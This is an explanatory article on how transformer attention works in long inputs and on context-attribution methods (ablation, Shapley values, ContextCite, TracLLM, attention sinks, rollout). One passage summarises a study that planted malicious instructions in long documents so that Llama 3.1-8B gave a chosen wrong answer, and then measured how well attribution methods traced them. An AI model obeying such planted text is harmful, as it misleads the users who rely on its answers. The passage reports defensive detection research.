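# Attention and causally important text in long contexts: attribution studies and the lost-in-the-middle effect

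## How a transformer reads a long input, and three claims about its attention

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that carries information from one part of a text to another through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformers, which were built for machine translation. Most language models now use only the half of that design that produces text from left to right.

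For each piece of text it processes, the model computes a weight for every earlier piece. These attention weights set how much each earlier piece contributes. They are easy to extract and add up to 1, so people often treat a word's weight as a measure of how much the model relied on it. This interpretation is most tempting for long inputs, because nobody can check by eye what a model relied on in a hundred pages, and models sometimes answer wrongly even when the right answer is in the text.

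### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. An 80-page contract with 500 words per page is about 53,000 tokens, so either window could hold it many times over. A clause on page 40 has about 26,000 tokens on each side.

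The model first uses a learned table to look up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next.

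Attention is the only one of these steps that moves information between positions. If the clause on page 40 influences the answer, that influence passed through attention somewhere in the model. This is a good reason to take attention weights seriously, but it doesn't show where in the model to look.

The attention step in each layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters and its own set of attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. A model with 40 layers of 32 heads has 1,280 heads. When it produces the first token of an answer about the contract, each head computes some 53,000 weights, for a total of about 68 million. To describe "the attention" that the model gave to page 40, a researcher therefore has to select certain heads or average over them.

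### How a head computes its weights

A head uses three learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query represents a token as the current one, and the key represents a token as a candidate for comparison with the current one. The value holds the content that the head passes on, weighted by how well the key matches the current token's query.

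To update the token at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides by the square root of *d*ₖ, the number of entries in a key, which gives a score. A function named softmax then turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell \le i} \exp(s_{i\ell})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

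The division is meant to help training. Dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the softmax's gradients too small for the model to learn from.

Suppose the tokens are "ninety", "days" and "notice", and the current token, "notice", has the query (1, 1, 0, 2). Each key has four entries, so the divisor is √4 = 2.

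| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ninety | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| days | (1, −1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| notice | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |

The exponentials add to 11.11, and each token's weight is its exponential divided by that sum. If the values are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the head's output is 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 2) + 0.245 × (2, 2), or about (3.15, 0.67). Another learned matrix maps this output back to the original vector's number of dimensions.

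Because the weights always add up to 1, each additional token reduces the weights on the others by an amount that depends on its score. If we insert, before "notice", a token with the same key as "ninety", the weight on "ninety" drops from 0.665 to 0.399. A token with a score of −3 has almost no effect, since it adds only 0.05 to the softmax denominator. It would take about 148 such tokens to reduce the weight as much as the single copy does. A long contract can contain both kinds of token, with thousands unrelated to a question and a few that closely resemble the answer.

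### Mask, residual connection and position

In a model that writes from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The model enforces this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so the softmax gives that token a weight of exactly 0. The vectors for page 40 of the contract therefore contain no information from pages 41 to 80 or from a question that the user types at the end. The mask also makes earlier tokens available to more positions. All 53,000 positions can draw on the contract's first token, while only the last token itself and whatever follows the contract can draw on the last token.

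Through a residual connection, each layer adds its output to the vectors it receives rather than overwriting them, so the vector at any position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe attention heads as moving information from one token's stream into another's. They point out that which token a head draws on is entirely separable from what it takes from that token. After a few layers, the vector at "notice" also carries information from other tokens.

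The dot product does not depend on word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens would not change any of their scores in the first layer. Models therefore need a positional encoding, which builds each token's position into the computation. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines of the position to each token's vector at the start. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common choice for standard multi-head attention.

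RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotations affect the dot product only through the difference between their angles, so the score depends on the two tokens' content and the distance between them, not on their absolute positions. For example, if a pair rotates by 0.1 radian per token, the rotations of a query at position 1,010 and a key at position 1,007 differ by 0.3 radian, the same as at positions 10 and 7. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, which in the original version range from 1 radian per token down to about one ten-thousandth of that.

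Attention scores under RoPE do not have to fade as distance grows. Su and colleagues argued that they do, and considered this desirable for language, but their argument rests on an upper limit for the score. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved that for any query and any distance, there is a key that receives its largest weight at exactly that distance. A trained model can therefore still give page 40 a large weight when the question comes after page 80, depending on the queries and keys it has learned to produce.

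### Log-probability and nats

To find out whether a passage influenced an answer, researchers look at the probability the model assigns to that answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They mostly use the natural logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. The log-probability is 0 for an answer with probability 1 and negative for any less probable answer.

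Log-probability is measured here in nats, and a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.72. If deleting a passage lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the log-probability falls from −0.11 to −1.20, a drop of 1.10 nats. A fall from 0.009 to 0.003 is also a drop of 1.10 nats, although the model would almost never have given that answer even with the passage. Accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right, can stay the same when the log-probability falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is a drop of 0.41 nats, but a model that always picks the most likely answer will still be right. Whether a passage appears to matter can therefore depend on whether results are reported in nats or in percentage points of accuracy.

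### Three claims

Research on attention in long inputs bears on three claims:

1. Attention weights do not reliably show which tokens mattered.
2. Accuracy depends on where the answer passage, the text with the needed fact, sits in the input.
3. Errors in long inputs happen because attention goes to the wrong text.

The first claim is about using attention weights to measure which tokens matter. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) describe the weights as often unreliable explanations of what a model does. They count a token as important if removing it (an ablation) substantially changes what the model generates.

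Claim 2 is about behaviour, so researchers can test it without examining the model's internals. Its best-known form is the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which accuracy is lowest when the answer passage is far from both ends of the input. This effect of position is different from context rot, the decline in accuracy and recall that Anthropic warns users about as the token count grows. A model could get worse with every added page and still do equally well on all pages of a given document.

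Claim 3 is causal. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) defends a version of it for tasks in which the model has to look up a fact. In this account, context rot results from competition for attention, because text that resembles the answer passage can draw more attention than the passage itself.

Anyone who says that a model misses the middle of a document because it attends to the beginning and the end is assuming that claims 2 and 3 are true. If their evidence is a chart of attention weights, they are also assuming that claim 1 is false.

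### One clause on page 40

An invented example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. An 80-page lease has a clause on page 40 that requires the tenant to give ninety days' notice. After the last page, the user asks for the latest date the tenant can give notice if she wants to leave on 31 December. The right answer is 2 October.

Suppose the model gets this right nine times out of ten, whichever page the clause is on. Averaged over heads, its attention falls mostly on the first token of the lease and some section headings, with very little on page 40. But deleting the clause cuts the probability of "2 October" from 0.9 to 0.01, a drop of 4.5 nats in log probability, while deleting the headings has no effect. An early layer may have carried the ninety days forward to a later token, where the final position picked them up. The remaining errors are mistakes in counting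 back the days, and they persist when an engineer forces the heads to attend to the clause. Claim 1 is therefore true here, but position makes no difference and misplaced attention doesn't cause the errors.

Now suppose the weights are accurate across the whole lease, so that deleting passages with large weights changes the model's answer and deleting passages with small weights does not. The model is right 95% of the time when the clause is on page 1 or page 80, but only 70% of the time when it is on page 40. The clause gets just as much attention in the wrong answers as in the right ones. The model uses the ninety-day figure but miscounts, and for some reason it miscounts more often when the figure comes from the middle of the document. In this version, Claim 2 is true and the other two are false, because the weights are accurate and show attention on the right text.

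The last version adds an annex with a superseded draft of the clause, which required thirty days. The model now scores 70% wherever the valid clause appears. When it is wrong, it answers "1 December" and most of its attention is on the draft. Deleting the draft corrects the answer, and so does forcing the attention heads to attend to the valid clause. Misplaced attention causes these errors, so claim 3 holds here. The clause's position has no effect, and the attention weights correctly identify the text that misled the model.

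Claims 1 and 3 can also both be true of the same model, but claim 1 makes claim 3 harder to establish. If attention weights are a poor guide to which text affected the answer, a small weight on page 40 is weak evidence that a lack of attention caused the wrong date. To show that it did, someone has to change the attention and see whether the answer changes. Liu measured attention without changing it, and so calls the evidence "predictive, not causal".

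## What it means for a token to matter, and how this is measured

To measure by ablation how much a piece of text mattered to an answer, researchers hold the model's original answer fixed, remove the piece, and compute how probable the same answer is now. Let *R* be the answer, *Q* the question and *C* the context, cut into *n* pieces that can be tokens, sentences or pages. For any selection *S* of those pieces, define

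$$f(S) = \log p(R \mid S, Q).$$

The causal importance of a group of pieces *G* is $f(C) - f(C \setminus G)$, measured in nats. The notice clause in the first version of the lease had an importance of 4.5 nats. The model processes the shortened text from scratch each time, so the measure also counts influence that reached the answer through other tokens.

Text can influence an answer without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it. Suppose the lease gives the landlord sixty days to return the deposit, and the model wrongly tells the tenant that she must give sixty days' notice. No sentence in the lease supports this answer, but deleting the deposit sentence would make it much less likely. An engineer investigating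 the error needs to see the deposit sentence, while the tenant needs the notice clause to check the answer.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The most direct attribution score is leave-one-out, the importance of a single piece:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(C) - f(C \setminus \{i\}).$$

Leave-one-out breaks down when the input contains the same fact twice. Suppose a lease states the notice period on page 40 and again in a summary at the front, and the right answer has probability 0.9 with either copy and 0.1 with neither. Deleting one copy leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0, although deleting both would lower the probability to 0.1. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe the same failure with a planted instruction and a genuine news sentence that both lead a model to the same release date.

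Giving the model each passage alone and checking whether it still produces the answer solves this for the two copies, but fails when an answer combines passages. For example, a model needs both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to tell that Alice is taller than Charlie.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, cover both situations. Imagine adding the pieces to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the answer's probability rises when piece *i* arrives. The Shapley value of *i* is the average rise over all possible orders:

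$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where *v*(*S*) is the probability of the answer given the pieces in *S*. With two copies of a fact, whichever comes first raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each copy averages 0.4.

| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither, one, both | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 |
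| Leave-one-out, each | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gain from the passage alone, each | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect of the context, here 0.8. But they are the same in both columns, so you need the leave-one-out scores to tell whether you could safely delete one of the passages. The zeros in the first column accurately measure how much the answer depends on each copy while the other remains, but they don't mean that the model ignored the fact. Repetition also lowers each copy's Shapley value. If the lease stated the notice period five times, each copy would get 0.16.

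### ContextCite: a linear model fitted to random ablations

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's answer probability for every subset of the pieces, which is already more than a million subsets for 20 passages. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, uses a small random sample of subsets instead:

1. Keep or delete each sentence of the context with probability ½.
2. Compute the probability *p* of the original answer given what is left, and convert it to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, while a linear formula does not, so log-odds are easier to fit.
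3. Repeat, for example 32 times, and fit a formula that predicts the log-odds as a constant plus a weight $w_i$ for each sentence kept. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.
4. Use $w_i$ as the attribution score of sentence *i*.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 ablations were enough to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer. Ordinarily, 32 measurements are too few to determine 98 weights, but with the penalty they can be enough, because most sentences have no effect on a given statement. If *k* out of *d* sentences matter, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to *k* log *d*.

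The linear formula assumes that the effects of separate sentences add up, which is not true of duplicated facts. In the lease with two copies, the log-odds are −2.20 with neither copy and +2.20 with one or both. The best linear fit, ignoring the penalty, gives each copy a weight of 2.20, so both get credit, unlike under leave-one-out. But the formula predicts a probability of 0.75 with one copy and 0.96 with both, when the true probability is 0.9 in both cases. With five copies, the weight of each falls to 0.27, because a random half of the lease nearly always contains another copy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues identify duplication as a likely cause of failure and advise users to set aside a few ablations to check the fit.

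### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the answer's log-probability changes when the numbers in a token's initial vector change slightly. To score a passage, researchers commonly add up the absolute values of these rates over all its tokens:

$$g_i = \sum_{t \in i} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log p(R \mid C, Q)}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_1,$$

where $x_t$ is the vector of token *t*. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass yield the scores for every token at once, however many passages there are.

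A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and a deletion is a large one. Taking absolute values also discards the direction of the effect, so a passage that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. Two common variants address the problem with large changes. Input×gradient multiplies each gradient by the token's vector, which estimates the effect of shrinking that vector to zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one, which takes several passes.

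### Two measures of quality

Nobody has a list of the true importance of every sentence, so researchers judge attribution methods by how well their scores predict further ablations. The top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* highest-scoring pieces together:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = f(C) - f(C \setminus \text{top}_k).$$

A bigger drop means the method found text that mattered more. The measure can be misleading when *k* is small. For example, if a method correctly ranks the two copies of the notice clause first and second, its top-1 drop is 0 and its top-2 drop is 2.20 nats.

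The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores at once. Researchers draw random selections $S_1, \ldots, S_m$ of the pieces, predict the effect of each selection by adding up the scores of the pieces it contains, and compare the predictions with the actual probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{p(R \mid S_j, Q)\bigr\}_{j=1}^m,\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\bigr\}_{j=1}^m\Bigr).$$

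Here $\tau_i$ is the score of piece *i*, and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists have the same order. Suppose three passages have scores 3, 1 and 0. The prediction is 4 for keeping the first two, 3 for keeping the first and third, and 1 for keeping the last two. If the actual probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the LDS is 1.

In tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on question answering and news summaries, ContextCite, using only 32 ablations, matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and averaged attention weights on both measures. But Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that the measures favour certain designs. The top-1 drop is nearly what leave-one-out computes, and the LDS uses the same kind of random ablation that ContextCite learns from. On Wikipedia questions with Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT, a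 fast approximation of leave-one-out, had a top-1 drop of 99.8, against 61.7 for ContextCite. ContextCite had a slightly higher LDS, 0.96 against 0.94.

The amount of text removed can also distort a comparison between methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a measure that treats each word's score as its probability of staying in the input and checks how well the remaining words preserve the model's output. On film reviews, random scores beat plain gradients, 0.132 to 0.087, but the random scores kept 80 words on average and the gradients only 21. After Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same share of the text, random scores came last on average for both models they tested. The top-*k* drop removes a fixed number of pieces, but a method that prefers long sentences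 still removes more text.

### Facts the model already has

A passage can be redundant because the model learned the same fact in training. If the lease repeats a notice period required by law, the right answer might have probability 0.88 without the clause and 0.9 with it. The clause then scores 0.02 nats, hardly more than an unrelated page about parking.

Trinh and colleagues created this situation on purpose. They fine-tuned three open models on a cybersecurity corpus and compared attribution scores before and after. Their benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that corpus and three from documents the models had never seen. After fine-tuning, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower, while those from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal vectors instead of output probabilities, barely changed. All four methods ranked the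 passages considerably differently after fine-tuning, with agreement between the old and new rankings of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When Trinh and colleagues used the scores to guess which passages came from the training corpus, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

They consider this a failure because they think a passage that supports the right answer should keep its score. Under the ablation definition, much of this is expected. A model that has learned the content of three of the six passages depends less on those three, so their scores should fall and the ranking should change. The finding is still a problem for anyone who uses low scores to discard evidence, because a low score can mean either that the text is irrelevant or that the model already knew its content. Asking the model the question without any context helps distinguish these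 cases. If it still answers correctly, a low score doesn't show that the passage fails to support the answer.

A passage can also become redundant when the model repeats its information in the reply. Suppose the model replies, "The lease requires ninety days' notice. The latest date is 2 October." Methods that score one sentence at a time hold the earlier sentences of the reply fixed. Deleting the notice clause from the lease therefore barely affects the date, because "ninety days" still appears in the reply's first sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with a birth year and an age. Scoring the whole reply at once avoids this problem, but no longer shows which passage each statement came from.

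### Deleting, replacing and masking text

All these scores also depend on how the text is removed. ContextCite deletes sentences, which can change the meaning of the remaining text. For example, if a text mentions John, then Charlie, then says where "he" likes to travel, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Deletion also brings the text on either side of the gap closer together, which changes the token distances that affect attention scores under RoPE.

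In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead leave the text in place and use an attention mask to hide it from every head. Huang and Chan set the vectors of removed tokens to zero. The effects differ even in a single head, such as the one that gave "ninety", "days" and "notice" weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Masking "ninety" raises the other two weights to 0.27 and 0.73. Setting its vector to zero makes its score 0, but it still receives 0.21 of the attention while contributing no content. If "ninety" is replaced with "thirty" and the two words have the same key, all three weights stay the same and only the content changes.

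In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much conclusions depend on whether tokens are deleted or replaced. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then calculated the win rate, which is how often the kept tokens preserved the model's prediction better than random selections of the same size. A win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

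For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens with the most attention won 86.4% of comparisons under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. The same explanation looks very good or worse than random, depending on the operation. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate was higher under replacement (91.8%) than under deletion (71.3%). Qwen 2.5's win rate on e-SNLI was about 77% under both operations. In five of 28 combinations of model and task, switching the operation moved the attention result across the study's 55% threshold for positive evidence.

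A third operation, in which Basu and Chakraborty overwrote the unselected tokens with a placeholder for unknown words, gave the most extreme result. GPT-2's win rate on short film reviews was 12.9%, compared with 59.8% under deletion. The researchers attribute the drop to degenerate outputs, since models like GPT-2 don't normally encounter placeholders. Unlike this kind of masking, an attention mask hides text without adding unfamiliar tokens to the input.

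Comparison with the random selections revealed that the attribution method did worse than chance in 18 of 56 deletion tests, mostly with gradients, which a raw score would not have shown. But these experiments removed 80% of each text, and no text was longer than 512 tokens. Removing one clause from an 80-page lease disturbs the input far less, so the 44-point gap on e-SNLI is a poor estimate of the error for the lease. The gap is still a good reason to repeat an important ablation with a second operation. Researchers face the same choice of operation when they mask filler to test whether length alone harms accuracy.

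### Why long inputs are expensive, and two ways to reduce the cost

The lease has about 2,000 sentences. Leave-one-out runs the model once per sentence, and each run covers nearly all 53,000 tokens, so attributing one answer takes about 106 million tokens. Doubling the length of the lease would quadruple that total, because there would be twice as many runs and each would be twice as long. ContextCite with 32 ablations processes under a million tokens, since each run keeps about half the text. Going from 98 sentences to 2,000 raises the number of ablations ContextCite needs by about two thirds, if the number of sentences that matter stays the same.

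TracLLM needs fewer model runs because it searches groups of passages before individual ones. The user chooses how many passages to find, *K*. The algorithm divides the context into somewhat more than *K* groups, scores each group, usually with Shapley values, and keeps the best *K*. It splits those in half and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage. For 200 passages and *K* = 5, it starts with eight groups of 25 and finishes after six rounds, with at most ten groups in each. With one random order of adding text per round, this takes at most 58 runs in total, compared with 200 for ordinary Shapley sampling. Wang and colleagues also average only the largest gains for each group, for example the top fifth, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning contributes nothing when it is added before the other passage the chain needs.

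The TracLLM paper tests TracLLM and other attribution methods on documents averaging 11,214 words, each with a malicious instruction inserted at five random places. The instruction made Llama 3.1-8B give a chosen wrong answer, and each method had to find the 100-word passages that contained it. Precision is the share of reported passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method reported.

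| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| Shapley, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |

Leave-one-out did badly because other copies of the instruction remained after each deletion, as in the example of the two-copy lease. The table doesn't show an advantage for TracLLM over running each passage alone, which did equally well in about a hundredth of the time. That simple method works best when each relevant passage is sufficient by itself, as every copy of the instruction was here. TracLLM should do better when an answer combines passages. Wang and colleagues proved that, with exact Shapley values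 and a large enough *K*, TracLLM finds all the responsible passages both when any one of them suffices and when all are necessary. However, it scores only the final *K* passages, so it predicts the effects of random ablations less well. In the comparison on Wikipedia questions with Qwen3-8B, its LDS was 0.76, against ContextCite's 0.96.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, went back to leave-one-out and showed that, under one assumption, the number of runs need not grow with the length of the input at all. They give each passage a dial *w* between 0 and 1 that gradually hides it from attention. For tokens, the formula for the attention weight becomes

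$$\alpha_{ij}(w) = \frac{(1-w_j)\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell \le i}(1-w_\ell)\exp(s_{i\ell})}.$$

At *w* = 0 the token is fully present, and at *w* = 1 the effect is the same as deleting it without moving any other token. Because the answer's log-probability varies smoothly with each *w*, a Taylor series can predict what happens when one *w* goes from 0 to 1. A single backward pass gives the first term for all passages. For the higher terms, the algorithm differentiates the gradient again along random directions. Each direction gives a noisy estimate for every passage, and averaging over several directions reduces the noise. The algorithm uses ordinary leave-one-out runs for the few passages whose estimates have the largest expected errors.

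Estimating all the values to within an error ε this way takes a number of runs proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of how many passages the document has. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the runs. Liaw and colleagues proved that no method restricted to querying the model's outputs and derivatives can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. The assumption, which they call stability, is that the terms of the Taylor series shrink quickly enough, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the input.

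So far there is little evidence for stability in language models. In the experiment, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question from 12 short paragraphs, only one of which was relevant. The researchers measured that paragraph directly and applied the algorithm to the other 11, where the terms shrank over the first four orders. They call the test a proof of concept and note that 12 ordinary runs might have been faster. It is unclear whether the terms would shrink as quickly across the 2,000 sentences of a lease. The algorithm also estimates leave-one-out values, so if a notice clause appeared twice, each copy would still score near 0.

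## Why attention weight and causal importance can differ

A token's attention weight might not match its causal importance, for several reasons that come from the transformer's design. Each makes unimportant text look important, hides text that mattered, or does both. This matters because attention weights would otherwise be a convenient substitute for ablation, which takes a lot of compute on long inputs, whereas the model computes attention weights anyway.

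### Weight times value

An attention head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.70 and another a weight of 0.05. At a weight of 1, the first token's value would add 0.1 to the answer's score, and the second token's value would add 8. At their actual weights, they add 0.07 and 0.40, so the token with a fourteenth of the weight contributes nearly six times as much.

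Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole weighted vector:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value, and $W^O$ maps the value back to the original number of dimensions. They applied this to BERT, an early transformer in which every token can attend to every other. They used 992 Wikipedia extracts of up to 128 tokens. On average, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x)$ within a head was 22% of the mean length.

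That modest spread followed a pattern. For the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the separator tended to contribute little to heads that gave it a lot of attention. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Charts of BERT's attention show large weights on separators and punctuation, but these tokens generally contributed little. BERT also had shorter vectors for common words. A word's rarity correlated at 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

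Length is still an imperfect guide, because direction matters too. In the earlier example with "ninety", "days" and "notice", the weights were 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245 and the values were (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), so the weighted vectors have lengths of 2.66, 0.18 and 0.69. But if only the second entry of the head's output affects the answer, "ninety" contributes nothing and "notice" contributes the most, 0.49. Long vectors can also cancel if they point in opposite directions.

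### Attention sinks

The softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful to that head. Trained models often put the unneeded weight on an attention sink, usually the first token. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average attention weight was above 0.3. In sequences of 64 tokens, 99% of LLaMA3-8B's heads met this threshold on natural text and 91% on random tokens, so sinks depend little on the first token's meaning. The share of heads with sinks tends to fall as texts get longer. The first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a type of attention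 whose weights don't have to add up to 1, no sinks appeared.

An attention head can output almost nothing by putting most of its attention on a sink token with a small value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the fact that a head's output can't be longer than the attention-weighted sum of the lengths of its value vectors. If a sink with a value vector of length 0.1 takes 0.9 of the attention and all other value vectors have length 10, the output has a length of at most 1.09. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that using sinks this way helps models avoid mixing information from different tokens too much. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers have confirmed the small value outputs of sinks in several model families, including LLaMA and OLMo, but that the process that shrinks them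 is still unclear.

So a sink usually has a large weight and contributes little content. Removing it can still have a large effect, because its weight moves to the other tokens. In the earlier example of a head with weights of 0.70 and 0.05, suppose the remaining 0.25 falls on tokens whose values add nothing. The total contribution is then 0.47. If a mask hides the first token, the other weights more than triple, and the total rises to 1.33, all of it from the second token. Masking the first token, which contributed 0.07, therefore changes the total by 0.86, about twice the effect of masking the second, which contributed 0.40.

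In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Setting the value of a do-nothing sink to zero made little difference to the model's final vectors, but taking attention away from the sink disrupted them. Whether a sink counts as important therefore depends on which ablation is used.

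Fesser and colleagues also found sinks that do carry content. Their value vectors have normal length, and the head adds much the same vector to every token that attends to them, which lets the model broadcast information across the whole input. In the largest image model they examined, do-nothing sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers and broadcasting sinks in the deeper ones. The two kinds look the same in a chart of attention weights. It is unclear how common broadcasting is in language models, but a large weight on the first token does not prove that the token is irrelevant.

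### Relay tokens and attention rollout

After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens. Suppose the full stop at the end of the notice clause attends to "ninety" in layer 1, and the last token of the input attends to the full stop in layer 2. A chart of attention in layer 2 would show a lot of weight on the full stop and none on "ninety". But the full stop's own text hardly matters, and deleting "ninety" would still change the answer because the full stop would no longer carry the number to the last token.

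Relays and sinks are hard to tell apart because both can be punctuation marks with large attention weights. The BERT results suggest that punctuation contributes little on average, but a few heads could still use full stops as relays.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace information back to the input through all the layers. For each layer *l*, it averages the attention weights over heads into a matrix $W^{(l)}$, mixes in the identity matrix *I* to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

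$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}.$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of the final vector at position *i* that rollout attributes to input token *j*. In the example, suppose that in layer 1 the full stop gives 0.9 of its attention to "ninety" and 0.1 to itself, while the last token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last token gives 0.8 to the full stop and 0.2 to itself. Rollout halves the weights on other tokens to account for the residual connection, so the path from the last token through the full stop to "ninety" gets 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. The full stop gets 0.22 and the last token gets 0.60. Rollout therefore gives "ninety" some credit even though the last token never attends to it directly, but still ranks it below the full stop.

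Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to rely on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these effects with the attention scores. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

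| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

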